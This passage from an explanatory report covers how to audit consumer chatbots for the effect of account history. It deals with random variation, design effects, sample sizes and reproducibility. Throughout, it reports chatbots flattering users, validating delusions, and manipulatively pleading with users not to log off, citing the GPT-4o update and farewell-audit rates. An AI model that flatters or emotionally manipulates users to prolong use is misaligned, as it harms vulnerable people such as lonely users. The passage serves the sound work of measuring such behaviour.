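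The largest change for long-term users came in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about signs of risk in a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, separately from ordinary memory, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. OpenAI tested its updates on both kinds of history.

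| Cases | Improvement in safe responses, one long conversation | Improvement in safe responses, several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after the updates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave users at very different levels of risk. The tests also used conversations designed to be difficult, so they don't show how often ChatGPT responds safely in ordinary use.

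*AI Psychosis* (2026), which is independent of the similarly named study above, supports the general idea. It found that delusion-related language can increase over a long conversation with a chatbot. The increase shrank or reversed when the chatbot received a running score of how delusional the conversation had become. A history may therefore be safer for the user if the model is explicitly warned about it.

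A safety summary, like the saved note about an eating disorder in the earlier example, could make ChatGPT more cautious with a long-term user than with a new account. But as of May 2026, the feature covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI did not describe an equivalent for flattery or for replies that discourage a lonely user from logging off, so a long history could still make ChatGPT's behavior worse in these ways without triggering a similar warning.

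## Random variation and whether results can be reproduced

An auditor needs to know how much a chatbot's replies vary by chance before attributing a difference between accounts to their history. If a new account gets a plain "good night" and a year-old account gets a plea to stay, the older account's history may explain the difference, but the new account might have received the same plea if the auditor had sent the message a minute later.

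### Why the same message gets different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the probability of token i as

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. In one of their examples, the likeliest of four candidates has a probability of 64% when T is 1, 87% when T is 0.5 and 45% when T is 2. The chosen token then becomes part of the text from which the model scores the next one. A reply that happens to open with "Already?" will probably continue very differently from one that opens with "Sleep well".

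Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and should therefore give the same reply every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

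The article traces the variation to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. For example, a computer that calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0, but one that calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gets 0.1. Such errors are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds to do a job that the ordinary software finished in 26, which may discourage companies from adopting it.

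The remedy may also be incomplete. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ran a model on similar software and repeatedly asked it to rank ten candidate solutions to a problem. Two well-formed answers to the same request matched 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was busy. They also sent identical requests to four commercial providers, where the typical rate of exact agreement ranged from 74% to 88%. Requests sent a day apart agreed about as often as requests sent on the same day, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by running every test on one day.

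Much of this variation affects only wording. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) examined prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier calculations when text repeats, as it does in a growing conversation. Turning it on changed the wording of 34% to 47% of answers to math problems, depending on the model. Average accuracy hardly changed, since 1% to 2% of answers went from right to wrong and a similar share went from wrong to right.

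Whether a model refuses a harmful request seems to be less stable. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), results flipped between runs at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, and testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. A single reply is therefore poor evidence about an account. The auditor has to send the message many times and count how often the behavior occurs.

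### Differences that stay with an account

Repeating a test on one account does not average out differences that affect all of that account's replies, such as those caused by product experiments. Before its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI ran a trial with a small number of users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version internally labeled "HH" became the favorite because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

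For a time, some users had a version that was more likely to flatter them and prolong conversations than the version others had. Suppose 5% of accounts are in a trial like this. An auditor with one account has a one-in-twenty chance of testing only the trial version, and repeating the test 1,000 times on that account would not reveal that most users have a different one. An auditor with 200 accounts would have about ten in the trial, roughly the same share as among all users.

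### How identical plans produce different histories

Chance affects only the measured reply on a fresh account, but on an aged account it has also affected everything that came before that reply. Hydari and Iqbal describe AI agents, systems that take actions as well as write text, as running in a loop where each output changes the information available at the next step, and an account with memory works in much the same way.

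Ma and colleagues found that simulated users with identical instructions can end up in different conversations. What the product saves then carries the difference into later conversations. If Dana mentions that she can't sleep, one account may save a note about loneliness and another a note about insomnia, depending on whether the chatbot happened to ask what was on her mind. By day 90, the chatbot on each account has spent months responding to a somewhat different person, although the auditor's plan was the same.

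Nobody has measured how far chatbot accounts diverge by chance over months, but multi-step work by AI agents gives some idea of the scale. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents the same financial data several times and asked whether it contained a real pattern. Two runs on identical data reached opposite conclusions 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Each run involved only one analysis, whereas an account accumulates chance differences over dozens of conversations.

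Even with a fixed script, an auditor who builds up a history on only one account per persona measures only one of the many histories that persona could have produced.

### Why an aged account is hard to test twice

An auditor can discard a new account after one conversation and open another. A researcher testing the model directly, outside the app, can save a history as text and supply an identical copy for every trial. But consumer apps don't let auditors copy an account as it stood on day 90 and return to that copy after each test.

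Each test may also change the account. If Dana says goodbye ten times in an afternoon, the product may save a note that she often struggles to end conversations, and that note could affect how it responds to her later goodbyes. Deleting the test chats may not reverse this, as Jarin and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

The first test on each aged account is therefore the cleanest, because no earlier test can have affected it. An auditor who runs several tests should randomize their order and report the results of first tests separately from those of later ones. A steady rise or fall in results from earlier to later positions would suggest carry-over. On ChatGPT, running the tests in temporary chats may help, but the auditor would still need to check afterwards that the saved memories had not changed.

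### How much repeated conversations are worth

Conversations on one account tend to resemble each other, because they share a history and perhaps a product experiment. They therefore provide less information than the same number of conversations on separate accounts. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

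Here m is the number of conversations per account, and the similarity ρ is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between accounts. If accounts don't differ, ρ is 0 and no precision is lost. If every conversation on an account has the same result, ρ is 1 and extra conversations on that account add no information. The margin of error grows by the square root of the design effect (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026).

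Suppose that an app discourages users from leaving in 30% of goodbyes, that ρ is 0.1, and that the auditor can afford 200 conversations.

| Accounts | Conversations on each | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 | ±6 points |
| 20 | 10 | 1.9 | 105 | ±9 points |
| 1 | 200 | 20.9 | 10 | ±29 points |

The last row is so imprecise because a ρ of 0.1 implies large differences between accounts. If the average rate is 30%, the rates of individual accounts would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so one account might easily have a rate of 15% or 45%. More conversations on that account would measure its rate more precisely but provide no information about other accounts. As *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out, any number of conversations on one account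 is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent observations, or 10 here.

An auditor with one account can't detect this problem from the data. On one app, every account might have a rate of 30%, while on another, a third of accounts might have a rate of 10%, a third 30% and a third 50%. A single account with a rate of 30% could belong to either app. Estimating ρ requires several accounts with at least two conversations each. An auditor who applies the usual formula to 200 conversations on one account will report a margin of ±6 points when the true margin may be ±29.

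The value of 0.1 is invented, and real values could be higher. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered 120 questions five times each, and answers to the same question had a ρ of 0.258. The 2,400 answers therefore gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. This similarity was between answers to the same question, not answers from the same account, but both kinds affect audits that send the same goodbye every time. The same reasoning applies to the laboratory experiments. Having only 38 students limits the precision of Jain and colleagues' study more than the number of answers does, and Jarin and colleagues' three repetitions of each configuration do not make up for having only two personas.

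Auditors can analyze their results without guessing ρ by using clustered standard errors, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. This method calculates the loss of precision from the similarities in the data, but it needs enough accounts. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20, a test with an intended false alarm rate of 5% may have a rate of 8% to 12%. The ±9 points for 20 accounts is therefore somewhat too narrow.

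### Detecting a rise, and what zero means

To find out whether history changes the rate, the auditor has to compare two groups, which takes more data than estimating one rate. Suppose the true rate is 30% on fresh accounts and 40% on aged ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent conversations needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353.

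If an auditor runs ten conversations per account and the correlation between conversations on the same account (ρ) is 0.1, each group needs 1.9 times as many conversations as it would if they were all independent. That comes to about 671 conversations, or 68 accounts, per group. If ρ is 0.3, each group needs 131 accounts.

The auditor can run a different number of conversations per account in each group. A fresh account stops being fresh after its first conversation if memory is on, so 353 fresh accounts with one conversation each would be a better control group than 68 with ten each. Aged accounts take months to prepare, so running ten conversations on each is appealing despite the risk that earlier conversations affect later ones. The auditor should also start with more accounts than the calculation requires. If 26% fail, as happened at sign-up in Morosini and colleagues' study of X, the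 auditor would need to start with about 92 accounts to end up with 68.

Many existing comparisons are much smaller than this. If a test of 20 fresh and 20 aged accounts, with one conversation on each, finds no significant difference, a rise of 10 or even 20 points is still quite possible.

Finding no cases also leaves some uncertainty. By the rule of three, a common approximation, if an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n with 95% confidence. Flourish had 0 manipulative replies out of 200 in the farewell audit, so its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, someone who said goodnight to the app every evening would get a manipulative reply about five times a year. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a case, according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and ruling out 0.1%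 takes about 3,000.

The rule assumes independence, so it can be badly wrong when a behavior affects only some accounts. Suppose one long-term account in twenty has a saved note that makes the chatbot plead with the user to stay at every goodbye. A sample of 20 aged accounts has a 36% chance of including no such account, and running more conversations on each account would not change that chance.

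### A controlled comparison

For a sound comparison, the auditor writes a set of personas, prepares several sign-ups for each, and randomly assigns each sign-up to become an aged or a fresh account before creating any accounts. Without random assignment, the aged accounts might all have older email addresses or come from one internet connection, and the product might treat them differently for that reason. Using several accounts per persona, such as four for each of 17 personas, also lets the auditor separate the effect of a persona, such as a lonely nurse, from random variation between accounts.

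The auditor then tests both groups in the same app, with the same messages, during the same period, so that the effect of a model update isn't mistaken for an effect of account history. Suppose fresh accounts show a rate of 30% in January and the aged accounts show 40% in April. If new fresh accounts also show 40% in April, an update is the better explanation.

Testing fresh and aged accounts in the same week is a minimum, because products can change within days. OpenAI finished rolling out its flattering GPT-4o update on a Friday, changed the app's hidden instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. An auditor who tested fresh accounts on the Wednesday before the update and aged accounts on the Saturday after it could have mistaken the update's effect for a dramatic effect of account history. Alternating between fresh and aged accounts within each hour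 would have prevented this.

Testing new and aged accounts at the same time ensures that a similar mix of model versions answers both. The aged accounts will still contain replies from older versions, as real long-term accounts do. The result therefore applies to people who used the product during the months when the test accounts were being aged, and someone who joins later may build up a different history.

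The auditor should also test each group with memory on and off. The table gives invented rates of replies that discourage leaving.

| Accounts | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Aged | 45% | 34% |
| Fresh | 30% | 30% |

The aged accounts have a rate 15 points higher than the fresh ones when memory is on. The part that depends on the memory setting is

(45 − 34) − (30 − 30) = 11 points.

The other 4 points might come from the age of the account, from information that the product uses even with memory off, or from chance. To help separate the effect of age, the auditor could open control accounts on the same day as the aged ones and leave them unused. If the fresh accounts' rates differed between memory on and memory off, the switch would probably be changing something besides memory.

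Those 11 points are harder to estimate precisely than the 15, because all four rates contain random error. If the conversations are independent, the auditor would need about twice as many in each cell to get the same precision. Testing the same aged accounts under both settings, in random order, would recover some of this precision because each account would serve as its own control.

The people who judge the replies shouldn't know which group or setting a reply came from. This is difficult because personal details in a reply, such as a mention of last month's night shift, can reveal the group. Removing these details would hide the group but could also remove the manipulative part, such as a reminder that the user has nobody else to talk to. One solution is to have some coders judge the full replies and others the edited versions, then report both results. If a language model does the coding,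 its judgments will vary, so the auditor should have it code a sample of replies more than once and compare its judgments on that sample with those of human coders.

### Repeating words, rates and conclusions

Another auditor reproducing such a study might be trying to get the same words, the same rate or the same conclusion, and each goal requires different information.

| Goal | What has to match | What the first auditor should publish |
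|---|---|---|
| Exact words | Every token | The full input, including hidden instructions and memories; model, software and hardware versions; temperature and random numbers; cached calculations; other requests in the batch |
| Rate | Two rates, within a margin set in advance | Personas and messages; dates and times; app version, subscription plan, country and settings; how the accounts were aged; results for each account in order; coding rules |
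| Conclusion | The answer to the study's question | Hypotheses and analysis plan from before the test; lost or excluded accounts; transcripts with the coders' labels; results under other reasonable analyses |

Outsiders cannot reproduce a consumer app's exact words, because only the company knows most of what the first row requires. When Zhu and Zhang repeated 100 requests to one provider a day later, 22 got a different ranking, although everything the provider reported about the model was unchanged, so recording the model's name is not enough. Full transcripts still let others check how the auditor coded the replies, and they are easier to publish for test accounts than for real users.

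Reproducing a rate is a more reasonable aim. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends that researchers state how closely results must agree and which sources of randomness the claim covers. For an audit, this means stating whether the margin covers variation between accounts or only variation among repeated replies on one account. Publishing results for each account lets others calculate ρ and plan a study of the right size.

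A conclusion can hold even when the rates change, but some conclusions are much less stable than others. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they analyzed the structure of a prompt, then repeatedly resampled the prompts to see whether the ranking changed. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, but the top two kept their places in only 68%. The choice between two equally defensible ways of combining repeated measurements also changed the results for four of the eight models.

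The farewell audit's ranking probably has similar weak points. PolyBuzz's rate (59%) was 2 points higher than Talkie's (57%), but the margin of error on that difference is about ±10 points even if all the conversations were independent, so another audit could easily reverse their order. The finding that PolyBuzz had a higher rate than Chai (13.5%) is much more reliable for new accounts.

All three kinds of reproduction become harder with time. Four of Sarkar's eight models became unavailable within ten weeks, so nobody can now rerun that study in full. A study that builds up account histories over three months is even harder to reproduce, because the product may have changed before the first result is published, and a second team would need another three months to build comparable histories.
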